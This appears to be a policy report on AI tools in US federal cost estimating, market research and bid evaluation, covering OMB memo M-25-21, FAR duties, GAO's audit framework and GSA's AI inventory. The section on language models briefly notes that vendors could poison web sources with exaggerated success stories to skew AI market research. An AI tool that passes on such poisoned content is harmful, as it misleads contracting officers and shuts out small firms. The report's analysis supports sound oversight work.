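# AI in Federal Cost Estimates and Market Research: Uses, Oversight and Audit Evidence

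## Government cost estimates, market research and where AI enters

Federal acquisition is how United States government agencies buy goods, services and construction. Before an agency signs a contract, its staff estimate what the purchase should cost, find out who could supply it and judge whether the price on offer is fair. Much of this work is reading, sorting and comparing documents, and agencies have begun to use artificial intelligence (AI) for parts of it. *Enhancing Acquisition Outcomes with Artificial Intelligence* (Barlow, Forbes and colleagues, 2024), a survey that the nonprofit research organization MITRE produced for Veterans Affairs, reported that some acquisition staff had already adopted AI and described 20 uses for 2035. A wrong estimate or an overlooked supplier can cost the public money without anyone noticing, so it matters how people check these tools and whether the checks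 work.

The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the common rulebook for federal purchases, is being rewritten. The FAR Council, which maintains it, brings together the White House's procurement policy office, the Department of Defense (DoD), NASA and the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs contracts that other agencies buy from. In 2025 the council began posting simplified model text for each part of the FAR. Agencies adopt that text through deviations, which are formal permissions to depart from the codified rule. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026), wrote that virtually all federal agencies had done so. The firm counted eight of 12 formal rulemakings under way by late September 2026, including those for Part 15, on negotiated contracts, and Part 36, on construction. The FAR Council (2026) had listed Part 10,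 on market research, in a notice in June. The older wording remains in the codified rule for now, for example in the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Part 10* (2026), but most contracting staff now work from the overhauled text.

### From need to award

In a hypothetical purchase, an agency office wants a help desk for one year, with four analysts to resolve its staff's computer problems. This office, usually called the program office, writes down what it needs. A contracting officer, the official with legal authority to sign the contract, is responsible for the decisions behind it.

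Market research is the work of finding out which suppliers and products can meet a need, on what terms and at what prices. Part 10 of the FAR Council's *FAR Overhaul* requires it before an agency writes new requirements, and again before the agency solicits offers or places an order above the simplified acquisition threshold, the dollar amount below which simpler procedures apply. In *Decision Intelligence*, Novak and colleagues from MITRE and the National Defense Industrial Association (2026) describe the usual sequence at the Pentagon. Staff first review the government's existing contracts, earlier market research and ratings of contractors' past performance. They then gather information from industry through public notices, trade events, meetings with companies and requests for information (RFIs), which ask firms what they could offer without committing anyone to buy. The program office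 should start the research, and the contracting officer judges whether it was adequate. Novak complains that teams spend hundreds of hours sorting and formatting the material, but often only a few interpreting it.

Under Part 10, the agency's market research must determine, in this order, whether a commercial product or service on an existing government-wide contract would meet the need; whether the agency could change its requirement so that one would; whether a commercial offering is available elsewhere; whether a supplier could modify one; and, if none of these options works, whether only an item already developed for government use will serve. For the help desk, staff would probably start with GSA's Multiple Award Schedule, a set of long-term contracts with pre-negotiated prices. Washington Technology's *Rewrite of market research rules aims to give agencies more flexibility* (2025) reported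 that the overhauled FAR no longer lists techniques that agencies must use, so staff can largely choose how to search. They must document the results in a way that suits the size and complexity of the purchase.

At about the same time, technical staff prepare the independent government cost estimate (IGCE), the government's own figure for what the purchase should cost, made without relying on the bidders' prices. For services, this mostly means multiplying hours by an hourly rate. For example, four analysts working 1,880 hours each, roughly a working year less leave and holidays, work 7,520 hours in total. At $62 an hour, which covers wages, overhead and profit, the estimate is $466,240.

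The FAR requires an IGCE for only some purchases. Part 36 of the FAR Council's *FAR Overhaul* requires one for construction above the simplified acquisition threshold and for architect-engineer services, based in both cases on a detailed analysis of the requirements. For construction, the contracting officer must have the estimate before any proposals arrive, which keeps the bids from influencing it. The codified wording, in the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *36.203 Government estimate of construction costs* (2026), is more demanding and requires as much detail as if the government were competing for the job. The overhauled text drops that comparison, and DoD and GSA have told their contracting staff to follow the overhauled text. For most other purchases, including help desks, an IGCE is customary but not required by the FAR, although an agency's own rules can require one. The FAR therefore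 barely regulates the form of a help-desk estimate drafted by an AI tool.

The agency then issues a request for proposals, and companies respond with a plan and a price. Part 15 of the FAR Council's *FAR Overhaul* makes the contracting officer the source selection authority, the person who picks the winner, unless the agency head appoints someone else. That official sets up an evaluation team with contracting, legal and technical expertise. The team may assess each proposal only against the factors in the request, such as the strengths and weaknesses of the technical plan and the company's record on earlier contracts. The final choice must represent the official's independent judgment, and the official must give written reasons for it. No federal acquisition rule governs how agencies may use AI in this step, according to Federal News Network's *Industry, legal experts urge FAR Council to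 set standards for AI* (2026), though general White House rules on government AI require safeguards for some uses.

The contracting officer must also determine that the winning price is fair and reasonable, and document why. For a purchase like the help desk, the method is price analysis, which compares the offered price with other prices or with an estimate, without examining the costs and profit inside it. Part 15 lists seven techniques, two of them preferred: comparing the price with the other offers, and comparing it with prices that buyers have paid before for the same or similar items. If that information is missing or insufficient, the officer may use rough yardsticks, published price lists, the IGCE, prices from market research or data from the bidder. The IGCE therefore matters most when there is little competition and the price history is poor.

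The contracting officer must adjust past prices for differences in quantity, terms and market conditions, and a price from long ago may not be a valid comparison. A catalog listing does not by itself make a price fair and reasonable.

### Four kinds of tool

People use "AI" in acquisition for several quite different kinds of software, and each goes wrong in its own way.

Rule-based price matching is the simplest method. A user enters a part number or job title and the offered price. The software finds the same entry in a database of contract prices and returns the matches, often flagging the offer if it exceeds them by a set margin. GSA's Price Point Plus Portal (the 4P tool), which the agency's inspector general has audited, made automated price comparisons for contracting staff. The typical error is a false match, such as comparing a price per box with a price per item, or matching two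 "analyst" jobs that demand very different experience. Stale or inflated database entries also distort every later comparison that uses them. A raw match doesn't include the adjustments that Part 15 requires, so someone still has to make them.

Statistical cost models predict a cost from a few measurable features of the purchase. Analysts fit a formula to past purchases, in the simplest case cost = a + b × size, with a and b estimated from the data. They then enter the size of the new purchase to get a predicted cost, and a good model also gives a range around it. Part 15 allows crude versions, such as dollars per pound or per horsepower, to highlight inconsistencies that call for more questions about price. For cost analysis, the more detailed review of a bidder's separate costs, it refers to models that are "appropriately calibrated and validated." The most common error comes from applying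 a model to a purchase outside the range of its data. A formula based on help desks with 200 to 2,000 users will still return a precise-looking figure for one with 20,000, but that figure may be worthless. Old data cause a similar but less obvious error when wages have since changed.

A machine-learning classifier sorts things into categories. Barlow and colleagues define machine learning as the capability of a machine to imitate intelligent human behavior, so that computers learn without explicit programming. A classifier learns from examples that people have already labeled, such as thousands of contract lines marked "help desk," "software" or "training." It then assigns a label to new text, usually with a score. An agency might use one to group purchases before comparing prices, or to pick out suppliers that seem to fit a need. Raising the cutoff score screens out more unsuitable firms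 but also drops more good ones. For market research, losing good firms is the worse problem, because a reviewer who sees only the shortlist cannot easily spot a company that is missing from it.

Staff use large language models to draft and search. Barlow and colleagues describe these models as neural networks that learn from a large body of text to predict the next word in a sequence. Staff supply a prompt, and often documents or a web connection, and get back prose or tables, such as a draft IGCE with the hours and rates filled in, a list of possible suppliers, or a market research report.

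Novak describes one such case but does not specify the type of model. A defense program office had 75 detailed RFI responses on a complex technical requirement. An AI tool matched each passage to the question it answered, standardized the vendors' terms and extracted details such as small business status. Within hours it produced sortable tables and summaries with citations to each vendor's submission. Reviewers then validated the output and resolved ambiguities in less than a day. The job would have taken four acquisition staff and additional technical experts several weeks by hand. Novak does not name the office or say how many errors the reviewers found, so the case is evidence of speed but provides little evidence of accuracy.

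Because language models generate likely text, their errors tend to look plausible. A model can fill a gap with a believable but invented wage rate, or a supplier that does not exist, worded just like a correct answer, and the same request can return different figures on different days. Web searches also bring the web's faults into the answers. Novak warns that companies could flood the web with exaggerated success stories, a form of data poisoning, and that well-known contractors will crowd out small and new firms at the stage meant to find alternatives. Novak favors these tools but writes that market research may be one of the riskiest places in acquisition to use them, since mistakes there carry through into the contract's structure and price.

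Products often combine several of these techniques. For example, a chat window may draw on a price-matching database, so a wrong answer can come from either the chat tool or the database.

### A wrong rate in the help-desk estimate

In the example of the four analysts, a language model drafting the IGCE might use $95 an hour instead of the correct $62, perhaps because a similar document included a network engineer's rate. The estimate would then be $714,400. A company's offer of $650,000 would look like a 9 percent saving, but it would be $183,760, or 39 percent, above the correct estimate.

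Several sensible checks would miss this error. The multiplication, the number of analysts and the hours are all correct, so a technical review of the labor hours would find nothing wrong. Someone who reads only the total sees a believable number in a tidy table, and automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output, makes them more likely to accept it.

A reviewer can catch the error by tracing the $95 rate to the contract or wage survey it came from and seeing that it applies to a different job. This takes a few minutes if the tool supplied a source, and may be impossible if it did not.

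Competition would also expose the mistake. If two other firms offered $470,000 and $490,000, the contracting officer would see that $650,000 was out of line, regardless of the estimate. A comparison with last year's help-desk contract, at perhaps $60 an hour, would also show this. Part 15 names these two comparisons as preferred. With one bidder and no usable history, the officer relies much more on the estimate, and the source check becomes the main way to catch the error. A second automated tool is a poor substitute for that check because it could draw on the same mislabeled rate and repeat the error.

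### Human review, audit and error controls

Whether such a use is under control comes down to three tests.

Human review means that someone is both able and obliged to correct the output. The contracting officer who documents the help-desk price as fair and reasonable is obliged to judge it, but the officer's ability to correct it depends on having time, knowledge and access to the sources. An officer who receives a total of $714,400 with no record of how it was reached can sign or refuse to sign, but has little basis for correcting it.

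In an audit, an independent body examines how AI was used. That body is the office of inspector general (OIG) within an agency, or the Government Accountability Office (GAO) for Congress. The audit has to check the tool's actual work. Auditors would find the $95 rate by comparing each rate in a sample of AI-drafted estimates with its source, but not by reading the agency's AI policy. Most audits happen after award, too late to save the money on this contract but in time to prevent the same mistake on the next one.

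Error controls are routines for testing a tool, tracing its figures to sources, logging its inputs and outputs, and correcting errors. Novak calls for several of these, including audit trails that log every AI interaction, and proposes a "sandbox" in which the Pentagon could try tools on real acquisition data before live use. Novak writes that agencies must now test a tool either on a real purchase or in a theoretical exercise. In the help desk example, testing would mean running the tool on old purchases for which staff already know the proper rates. Logging would let staff find every other estimate that used the $95 figure.

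## Rules that require human oversight of these tools

No acquisition rule specifically covers AI in bid evaluation. Oversight of these tools instead comes from general White House policy on government AI and from older procurement law, which applies to officials regardless of the software they use.

### The high-impact test in M-25-21

*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025) sets the White House policy. Russell Vought, director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, issued it on April 3, 2025 as memorandum M-25-21. It covers nearly every executive agency, including DoD, but excludes AI that is part of a national security system. Its main aim is faster adoption, and its mandatory safeguards apply only to what it calls high-impact AI.

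AI is high-impact if an agency relies on its output as "a principal basis" for a decision or action, and the effect of that decision or action is "legal, material, binding, or significant" for at least one of these:

1. the civil rights, civil liberties or privacy of a person or organization;
2. a person's or organization's access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment "and other programs";
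3. a person's or organization's access to government services or resources that are "critical";
4. people's health and safety;
5. public safety or critical infrastructure;
6. "strategic assets or resources," including high-value property and information that the government has marked as sensitive or classified.

OMB also lists 15 categories that it presumes to be high-impact, such as medical diagnosis, federal hiring and decisions on benefits. If an agency thinks a use in one of these categories falls outside the definition, it must explain why in writing to its chief AI officer. Procurement is not on the list. The list is not exhaustive, so a procurement tool can still be high-impact, but an agency that decides a tool is not high-impact does not have to send the officer a written explanation.

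M-25-21 requires seven practices for a high-impact use. The agency must test the tool before deployment. If the agency has no access to the code, it can test the tool by sending it queries and checking the answers. It must also complete an impact assessment covering the tool's purpose, data, likely effects and costs. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the tool must review the assessment, and an official must sign it to accept the risk. The agency must monitor the tool's performance after deployment, with periodic human review, and train its operators. It must also provide human oversight, with a fail-safe where practicable; offer affected people a timely human review and an appeal where appropriate; and take feedback from users and the public.

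Agencies had until April 3, 2026 to put these practices in place, and they must stop using any high-impact tool that does not comply. Pilots are exempt if they are limited in scale and duration, the chief AI officer has certified them, people can opt out where possible, and the agency applies the practices where practicable. The chief AI officer can also waive a practice for a particular tool by finding in writing that it would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must recertify the waiver every year and report it to OMB within 30 days, and the agency must publish a summary with its reasons.

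Vought's memo requires human oversight "suitable for high-impact use cases," but it sets no minimum for the time reviewers get, the sources they see or the share of errors they should catch. A losing bidder cannot enforce the memo directly because it creates no rights for the public.

An office must also decide whether its software counts as AI. M-25-21 covers machine learning and generative AI even when the model is simple, so a cost formula fitted to past purchases probably qualifies. The memo excludes systems that follow only human-defined rules, such as a rule-based price-matching tool, although a false match can do as much damage as an invented wage rate.

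It is less clear whether the memo covers AI features inside ordinary office software. Its definition of an AI system excludes common commercial products with embedded AI, such as word processors. Covington's *OMB Issues First Trump 2.0-Era Requirements* (2025), a law firm's summary, describes OMB's policies as aimed at software people use mainly for its AI. But the memo also applies to any "system functionality" that relies on AI. A drafting assistant inside a word processor seems to fit both the exclusion and this provision.

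### Estimates, shortlists and scores under the test

A language model that drafts an IGCE is probably not high-impact. In a competitive purchase, the estimate is one reference point among several, so it is hardly a principal basis for the price decision. It could be one when there is a single bidder and no price history. Even then, an inflated estimate costs the government money, and ordinary federal spending is not among the six protected interests. The closest is "strategic assets or resources," which could arguably include a billion-dollar contract but almost certainly not a $466,240 help desk. So in the example of the wrong $95 rate, M-25-21 would not have required anyone to test the tool, train its users or monitor its errors. The agency might not even have to list the use separately in its public inventory, because OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* lets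 agencies report AI-written first drafts collectively unless a use is high-impact.

The text is least clear for a tool that shortlists suppliers. A company left off the list may lose its chance to compete, and the second and third interests protect organizations. But the memo does not specify whether a chance to sell to the government counts as access to a program or to a critical resource.

Omitting a firm from the list has little effect if the agency publishes an open solicitation, because the firm can still bid, but it may be decisive if the agency invites only the listed firms. A tool that finds too few capable small businesses could also lead an agency to give up a set-aside (a competition reserved for such firms), which looks much more like a "program." Vought's memo includes errors of this kind in its account of AI risk, which covers cases where nobody notices that a decision took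 place, as when a tool "silently declines to take an action." But that account doesn't widen the definition of high-impact AI.

A tool that scores proposals is the most likely to count as high-impact AI. An award is legally binding and clearly matters to the bidders, but an agency would still have to accept that a federal contract counts as one of the "programs" or "resources" in the definition. *AI strategies and compliance plan* (Whitman, 2025), GSA's response to OMB, gives some support for that reading because it ties the extra requirements for high-impact AI to potential risks to individuals or businesses. If an official simply adopts the tool's ranking, the use is probably high-impact.

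The rule is less clear when an official reviews the scores first. M-25-21 allows a high-impact finding "whether there is or is not human oversight," but according to a footnote, AI can be part of a sensitive decision without being a principal basis for it. In August 2026, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring, concluded that AI used for a comparable task, evaluating job applicants, is not high-impact in most instances, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). OPM reasoned that an output generally isn't a principal basis for a decision if an official independently reviews the supporting data, evaluates the logic and then adopts the work. OPM added that oversight alone is not enough to qualify for the exemption, and that the official's own review has to supply the justification for the decision.

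Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, objected that a tool can summarize and recommend job candidates, and strongly influence who gets the job, without being subject to the minimum practices. The same is true of a tool that ranks bidders.

OPM's guidance covers hiring and does not bind contracting offices. If those offices adopted its reasoning, a scoring tool would not count as high-impact when the source selection official exercised independent judgment. The FAR already requires that judgment, so testing and training would become mandatory mainly where the official had already broken the acquisition rule. An agency that skips the testing and training will also find it harder to tell whether its officials are reviewing the scores or just approving them.

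One presumed category includes AI translation for an interaction that directly informs an agency decision, so it might unintentionally cover some bid evaluations. If an office relied mainly on a machine translation of a foreign supplier's answers, the presumption could apply to the translation tool even though it doesn't apply to the scoring tool.

Each agency makes these classifications itself, and some do it poorly. The Small Business Administration's inspector general found that the agency needs to classify its high-impact uses better (FedScoop, *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game*, 2026).

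### Duties in procurement law

Procurement law places duties on officials, so it applies to their use of all three tools, whether or not a tool is rule-based. An AI-drafted estimate can support the price determination that Part 15 requires of the contracting officer, but cannot replace it. In the help-desk purchase, an officer who accepted a price of $650,000 because the estimate was $714,400 would be answerable for that decision even though a model supplied the rate. However, the duty concerns the officer's conclusion and leaves officers a lot of freedom to decide how closely to check the estimate behind it.

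The source selection official must likewise exercise independent judgment, and a losing bidder can challenge the written reasons for the decision in a bid protest. Section 15.308 of the codified rule lets the official use reports and analyses prepared by others. An AI tool's scores probably qualify, as long as the official can explain the choice without just citing the scores.

Section numbers need some care in citations during the overhaul. A number such as 15.308 refers to the codified rule, and the model text that contracting staff now follow may number the same duty differently. The part numbers for market research (10), negotiated contracts (15) and construction (36) have stayed the same.

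The law calls work inherently governmental when it is so closely tied to the public interest that only federal employees may do it. Subpart 7.5 of the codified FAR gives examples from procurement: deciding what to buy, voting on a source selection board and awarding contracts. It lists contractors' service as technical advisers to such a board separately, under work that is not inherently governmental but can come close.

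Subpart 7.5 is meant to stop agencies from handing public decisions to contractors. It has no provision on software, so it applies to AI only by analogy. A vendor's tool that gives evaluators a second opinion resembles the technical adviser. If the evaluators always follow its ranking, it is much closer to a voting member, and an agency would struggle to defend giving a contractor's software a vote that it could not give the contractor's employees. The subpart may also change, because it belongs to the part on acquisition planning, a subject of the first four proposed rules in the formal rewrite, according to Law360's *FAR Council Takes Aim At Acquisitions, Contract Terminations*.

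Auditors depend most on the duty to document the file. Subpart 4.8 of the codified FAR requires a file that gives a complete history of the transaction, and it lists the government's estimate among the normal contents. The finished IGCE is therefore preserved, but the subpart does not clearly require agencies to keep the prompt, the documents that the model drew on or the earlier drafts, which a reviewer would need to trace the $95 rate.

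National Archives guidance from August 2026 leaves the same gap. *National Archives says agencies' AI use does not automatically create federal records* (Graham, 2026) reports that the Archives told agencies when to preserve AI-related material and when not to, and noted that no single approach fits every case. An office could plausibly keep a file that looks complete and still be unable to explain where a number came from.

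### Why the memo on buying AI has little effect here

OMB issued a second memorandum, M-25-22, in April 2025 to help agencies acquire AI responsibly, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026). *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies*, a summary by the law firm Hunton, describes it as a complement to M-25-21. M-25-22 governs an agency's purchase of a price-analysis tool, but not the price analyses that staff later do with it.

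Good purchase terms can still give those staff something to check a suspicious rate against. M-25-21 encourages agencies to document a purchased tool's limitations and the origin of its data, and to test the tool in real-world conditions. It also recommends terms that stop vendors from using agency data to improve their commercial products without express permission, which matters if the data include a bidder's prices.

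Purchasing rules apply much less to tools that an agency builds itself. They also exclude common commercial products that have embedded AI but that people use mainly for other purposes. GSA (2026) repeats this exclusion in its own directive. The exclusion could apply to the spreadsheet program that someone uses to prepare an IGCE.

GSA added its own contract language in October 2026, issuing it as a deviation for new contracts ahead of formal rulemaking (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). The language took effect on October 19 (Robles, 2026, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*). Like M-25-22, it covers the AI that the government buys and would affect a contracting officer's estimate only through the AI product used to prepare that estimate.

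### Agency policies and bidders' data

GSA's rules for its own staff go further than M-25-21 in some respects. Whitman lists automated drafting of procurement language, market research summaries and acquisition strategies among the agency's AI uses, and does not label them high-impact, unlike the face-matching software on the government's Login.gov website. GSA still requires structured testing of every AI system before production use, followed by performance monitoring, periodic human review and annual re-registration. An oversight committee reviews requests to use AI. GSA had granted no waivers as of September 30, 2025.

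These controls apply to the tool as a whole. A periodic review could find that a drafting tool performs well on average and still miss a wrong rate in one estimate, so someone has to check the estimate as well.

A badly worded exemption in GSA's plan lifts the high-impact requirements "when evaluating a potential vendor," or an AI product not yet in use, solely for acquisition decisions. The context suggests that GSA means trying out AI products before buying them. But read literally, the exemption could also cover a tool that evaluates bidders, the acquisition use with the strongest case for safeguards.

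GSA signed the binding policy, directive 2185.1C, on March 11, 2026. It applies to employees and contractors. The names of the oversight bodies have changed since then. A presidential order of September 29, 2026 required agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence," and GSA's *SI governance* now lists a chief SI officer and an SI oversight committee. According to Dickey's *AI by any other name*, existing legal definitions remain unchanged for now.

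The Procurement Integrity Act sets the firmest limit on what staff may type into a tool. It forbids officials to knowingly disclose bidders' proposal information, or the government's source selection information, before award unless the law permits it. Pasting a bidder's hourly rates into a public chatbot could violate the act. Federal rules also class source selection information as controlled unclassified information, which staff may process only on suitably protected systems. GSA's own, more general rule bars staff from using sensitive data with AI without explicit clearance and a valid authorization to operate, the formal security approval for a system. Whitman gives no separate rule for proposals. Together these provisions in effect ban unapproved tools, without ruling out a secure system inside the agency.

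The same statute applies to DoD's contracting staff. M-25-21 does too, except for AI in national security systems, where OMB refers agencies to separate policies such as DoD's responsible AI strategy. DoD is also exempt from inventorying individual AI uses, so outsiders can see less of how it classifies an estimating tool. In October 2026, the Pentagon's head of pricing and contracting policy sent acquisition leaders a memo on AI. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that the memo supports President Trump's directives on "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality" in the AI that the department buys. Because the memo covers purchases, it offers little help to an officer who has to check a model's arithmetic or sources.

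### GAO's accountability framework

GAO published an AI accountability framework in June 2021 that gives auditors criteria to test against, though agencies have no legal duty to adopt it. The framework has four principles: governance, data, performance and monitoring. For each principle, GAO lists key practices, questions for the agency and audit procedures.

An auditor applying the governance questions to an IGCE tool would establish who is responsible for it and what the agency wants from it. On data, the auditor would ask where the labor rates came from and whether they are reliable. The performance practices call for defined measures of accuracy, evidence that the tool meets them, and procedures for human supervision. Monitoring includes checking for drift, which here might mean that wages have risen while the tool still uses old rates. It also includes traceability, so an auditor could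 ask the agency to show how the tool arrived at $95.

The framework applies whether or not a tool is labeled high-impact, so auditors can use it on an estimating tool to which OMB's minimum practices do not apply. It does not set an acceptable error rate, so the agency has to decide how many wrong rates in a hundred it will tolerate. If the agency has never done so, auditors can report that as a weakness before reviewing any estimates.

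## What agencies disclose about their AI acquisition tools

Auditors need to know that a tool exists before they can ask where its labor rates came from. The main public record of agencies' AI tools is the AI use case inventory, a list that most federal agencies must publish each year. For 2025, 56 agencies reported 3,611 uses, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025*. The agencies labeled 445 of these uses (about 12 percent) high-impact, including 215 at the Department of Veterans Affairs.

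Other counts of the same inventory differ. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), a think tank analysis, covers 41 agencies and puts growth since 2024 at 69 percent, while Government Executive put it at 105 percent. They started from different 2024 totals. Government Executive used 1,757, and the Brookings percentages imply about 2,130. Some of the growth also comes from fuller reporting. A NASA spokeswoman said in FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* that the agency went from 18 entries to 425 without any major change in its use of AI.

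None of these analyses gives a total for acquisition tools. FedScoop found that science was the most common subject, followed by administrative functions, and that agencies had left the subject blank in a significant portion of entries. Filtering by subject would therefore miss some procurement tools, and finding them requires a keyword search of the entries.

### What agencies have to report

For each use it reports individually, an agency describes the problem, the expected benefits, the outputs and the data behind the model. OMB asks about testing, independent review, monitoring, operator training, fail-safes and appeals only if the use is both fully deployed and high-impact. An agency can therefore skip those questions for a tool that drafts IGCEs if the tool is still being piloted or the agency does not consider it high-impact. Most of the questions are multiple choice, and none covers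 how often the tool makes mistakes, whether a person checks each output or how often reviewers correct it.

Agencies often omit even required information. Brookings found that more than 85 percent of deployed high-impact AI uses lacked some of the required information about risk controls. The public cannot tell whether the agencies lack the controls or only failed to report them.

Agencies can also sometimes avoid the high-impact label. FedScoop counted 110 uses that OMB's rules presume to be high-impact but that agencies decided were not. Valerie Wirtschafter, who analyzed the inventory for Brookings, told FedScoop that many agencies had argued that the AI was not the "principal basis" for a decision, a definition she called "extremely narrow." Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, suggested that it would be much easier to determine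 whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all. By that standard, a tool that scores proposals would count even if an official reviewed every score.

The biggest gap in disclosure about cost estimates is the use of general-purpose chatbots. OMB allows collective reporting for 20 common uses of AI, including writing first drafts, summarizing long reports and searching agency information. The US International Trade Commission used this option in its *2025 Inventory of AI Use Cases* (2026). One line covers every first draft that its staff produce with Microsoft's Copilot, with an estimated 1 to 100 users. The line would be the same whether or not any of them had used Copilot to draft an IGCE.

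More than three quarters of the large agencies reported giving a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees, an OMB official said at an event that FedScoop covered. Those employees presumably include contracting staff. A chatbot is also the easiest way to draft an estimate with AI, so drafting with one may well be the most common use, even though it has the poorest public record.

Agencies may withhold inventory entries from the public where disclosure law allows it, but OMB forbids withholding them merely because a tool is internal or to avoid embarrassment. Some agencies also file late. FedScoop reported that the Small Business Administration posted its 2025 inventory two months after the deadline.

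### A search of GSA's inventory

GSA, which builds much of its own acquisition software, has 49 entries in its 2025 AI inventory, last updated on April 28, 2026. Thirteen are labeled "Procurement & Financial Management". Of these, seven are in pre-deployment (in development or being purchased), one is in a pilot and five are deployed. The five deployed tools classify past spending, check product photos, review solicitations, monitor the agency's strategy and analyze its real estate, but none estimates costs or evaluates offers.

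A search of the names and descriptions of all 49 entries gives these results:

| Search term | Matching entries | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| "cost estimate" or "IGCE" | None | – |
| "price analysis" | None | – |
| "proposal" | None | – |
| "market research" | LaborMatch IQ | Pre-deployment |
| "pricing" | LaborMatch IQ; Pricing Policy Chatbot | Pre-deployment; pilot |
| "solicitation" | Solicitation Review Tool; a second version for disability access rules | Deployed; pre-deployment |

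LaborMatch IQ is the closest match to the help-desk example. GSA wants it to find market prices for services through retrieval-augmented generation, in which software looks up relevant records and a language model writes an answer from them. An analyst preparing the help-desk estimate could ask for the going rate and, ideally, get $62 an hour along with the contracts it came from. If the software retrieved a network engineer's record instead, the model could write an equally fluent answer giving a rate of around $95. GSA lists better accuracy as one of its aims but publishes no target for it. The table on GSA's website has 49 entries but no columns for the high-impact label, testing or human review.

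The Pricing Policy Chatbot sounds similar but answers staff questions about pricing rules, not prices. GSA was not the first agency to try AI for market research. The Department of Homeland Security began exploring it in 2019, according to Simpson's *The Birth and Testing of a New AI Tool for Market Research*.

Several other entries cover tasks related to the estimate. Two concern ASSIST, a GSA acquisition system. One tool would copy data from incoming files into contract records, which now takes 45 minutes to an hour per contract. GSA hopes to cut that time by 80 percent. The other would sort and summarize the 20 to 50 documents in each electronic contract file. An error by either tool could be hard to notice later, because staff would search and compare records that already contained it. For example, if the software filed a superseded wage schedule as the current one, the next person to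 prepare an estimate might use the old rates.

In another project, GSA is testing whether an AI assistant can coach staff as they write requirements. The stated goal is for the assistant to be about as accurate and reliable as experienced human facilitators, which gives GSA a benchmark for evaluating it. Most of the other entries describe only the time or effort that GSA hopes to save. All three projects were still in pre-deployment.

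The keyword search cannot find tools that GSA does not class as AI, which is probably why the 4P tool and its replacement are missing. It also misses uses inside broad entries, such as "Tier 1 Use Cases," a deployed entry that covers an unspecified number of experiments with non-sensitive information.

*Strategies for OMB Memorandum M-25-21* (Whitman, 2025) lists automated drafting and AI "co-pilots" that gather regulations, validate inputs and generate recommendations for contracting officers. Neither use has an obvious counterpart in the inventory. The list mixes current and planned uses, so GSA may not have built these yet. Or they may run on USAi, GSA's shared AI platform, which has one inventory entry for all its uses.

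Other agencies' lists can be even less informative. The *Business Unit AI Use Case Matrix* (2026) from the Government Publishing Office (GPO), a legislative branch agency, includes chatbot uses for solicitations, source selection and pre-award documents. It describes the source selection use only as "Content Creation and Analysis." The matrix has a column for the tool "to be used," which suggests plans more than working systems, and it has no column for testing or review.

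### CALI and the Solicitation Review Tool

GSA's best documented tool for reviewing proposals was Contract Acquisition Lifecycle Intelligence (CALI), a machine-learning system. GSA's *AI Inventory*, an older list, sets out how it was supposed to work:

1. The contracting officer sends the solicitation and all the proposals to a source selection module, which passes them to CALI.
2. CALI analyzes each proposal in four areas: its format, its forms, the company's formal statements about itself (known as representations and certifications), and its compliance with the solicitation's requirements.
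3. The members of the evaluation team review the results in CALI.
4. The team sends its final results back to the source selection module.

The first three areas are mostly mechanical. In the help-desk purchase, CALI might flag a missing required form, and an evaluator could confirm this in seconds. The fourth is harder. Suppose the solicitation requires support until 8 p.m. and a company promises "extended evening coverage." An evaluator will probably read the passage if CALI marks the requirement as unmet, but has little reason to look if CALI wrongly marks it as met. GSA doesn't specify in its description whether evaluators had to read the full proposals or could work from the results alone, which largely determines whether they would catch such an error.

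At the time, GSA was training CALI on sample end user license agreements, the contracts that set out how a customer may use software. Good results on these would be weak evidence that CALI could judge whether a service proposal met its requirements, because a license agreement is very different from a staffing plan for a help desk. GSA listed the tool as in implementation and gave no error rates.

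CALI is probably no longer in use, at least under that name, because GSA's published 2025 list does not include it. OMB requires agencies to report a discontinued tool as retired in the next year's inventory. GSA's list has no retired entries, so GSA may have dropped CALI before the 2024 inventory. It may also have renamed the tool or made a reporting mistake. The public entries contain no evidence that CALI failed a test or that GSA found errors in its results.

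GSA disclosed more about quality checks for the Solicitation Review Tool, which collects the government's own information technology solicitations from its contracting website. A language-processing model looks for required compliance wording and marks a solicitation as noncompliant if it finds none. GSA wrote in an archived January version of its *AI use case inventory* (2025) that it asks each agency to validate the tool's predictions and conducts random manual reviews every month. It classified the tool as affecting neither rights nor safety.

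Random reviews can catch errors that ordinary use would miss. Someone who checks only the flagged solicitations will find false alarms but not the noncompliant documents that the model passed, while a random sample can include both. Random checks of AI-drafted IGCEs would have the same advantage. GSA's entry is good evidence of a sensible procedure, but it can't be used to judge the tool's accuracy because GSA did not publish the sample size or the number of mistakes it found. GSA's 2025 web table covers only the problem that each tool addresses and doesn't mention the reviews, though GSA may well still conduct them.

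### GSA's chatbot and the planned Procurement Ecosystem

GSA's entry for its staff chatbot, GSAi, reveals little about how it could be used in acquisition. The entry lists the chatbot as deployed for "general productivity support," with drafting, research and coding as examples. Larry Allen, GSA's chief acquisition officer, was more specific in Washington Technology's *Inside GSA's AI strategy*, saying the chatbot could speed up market research, improve statements of work and "help with evaluating some of the offers." Allen added that contracting officers would still decide how to spend the money.

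It is unclear how far GSA had gone with this, since Allen also spoke of ideas that the agency was still "talking about." But evaluating offers is the acquisition use most likely to count as high-impact, and a reader of the inventory entry would not know that GSA was considering it. The promise that officers will decide covers only the last step. If an officer reads a chatbot's summary of four offers and it leaves out a weakness in one of them, the officer can decide independently but with incomplete information.

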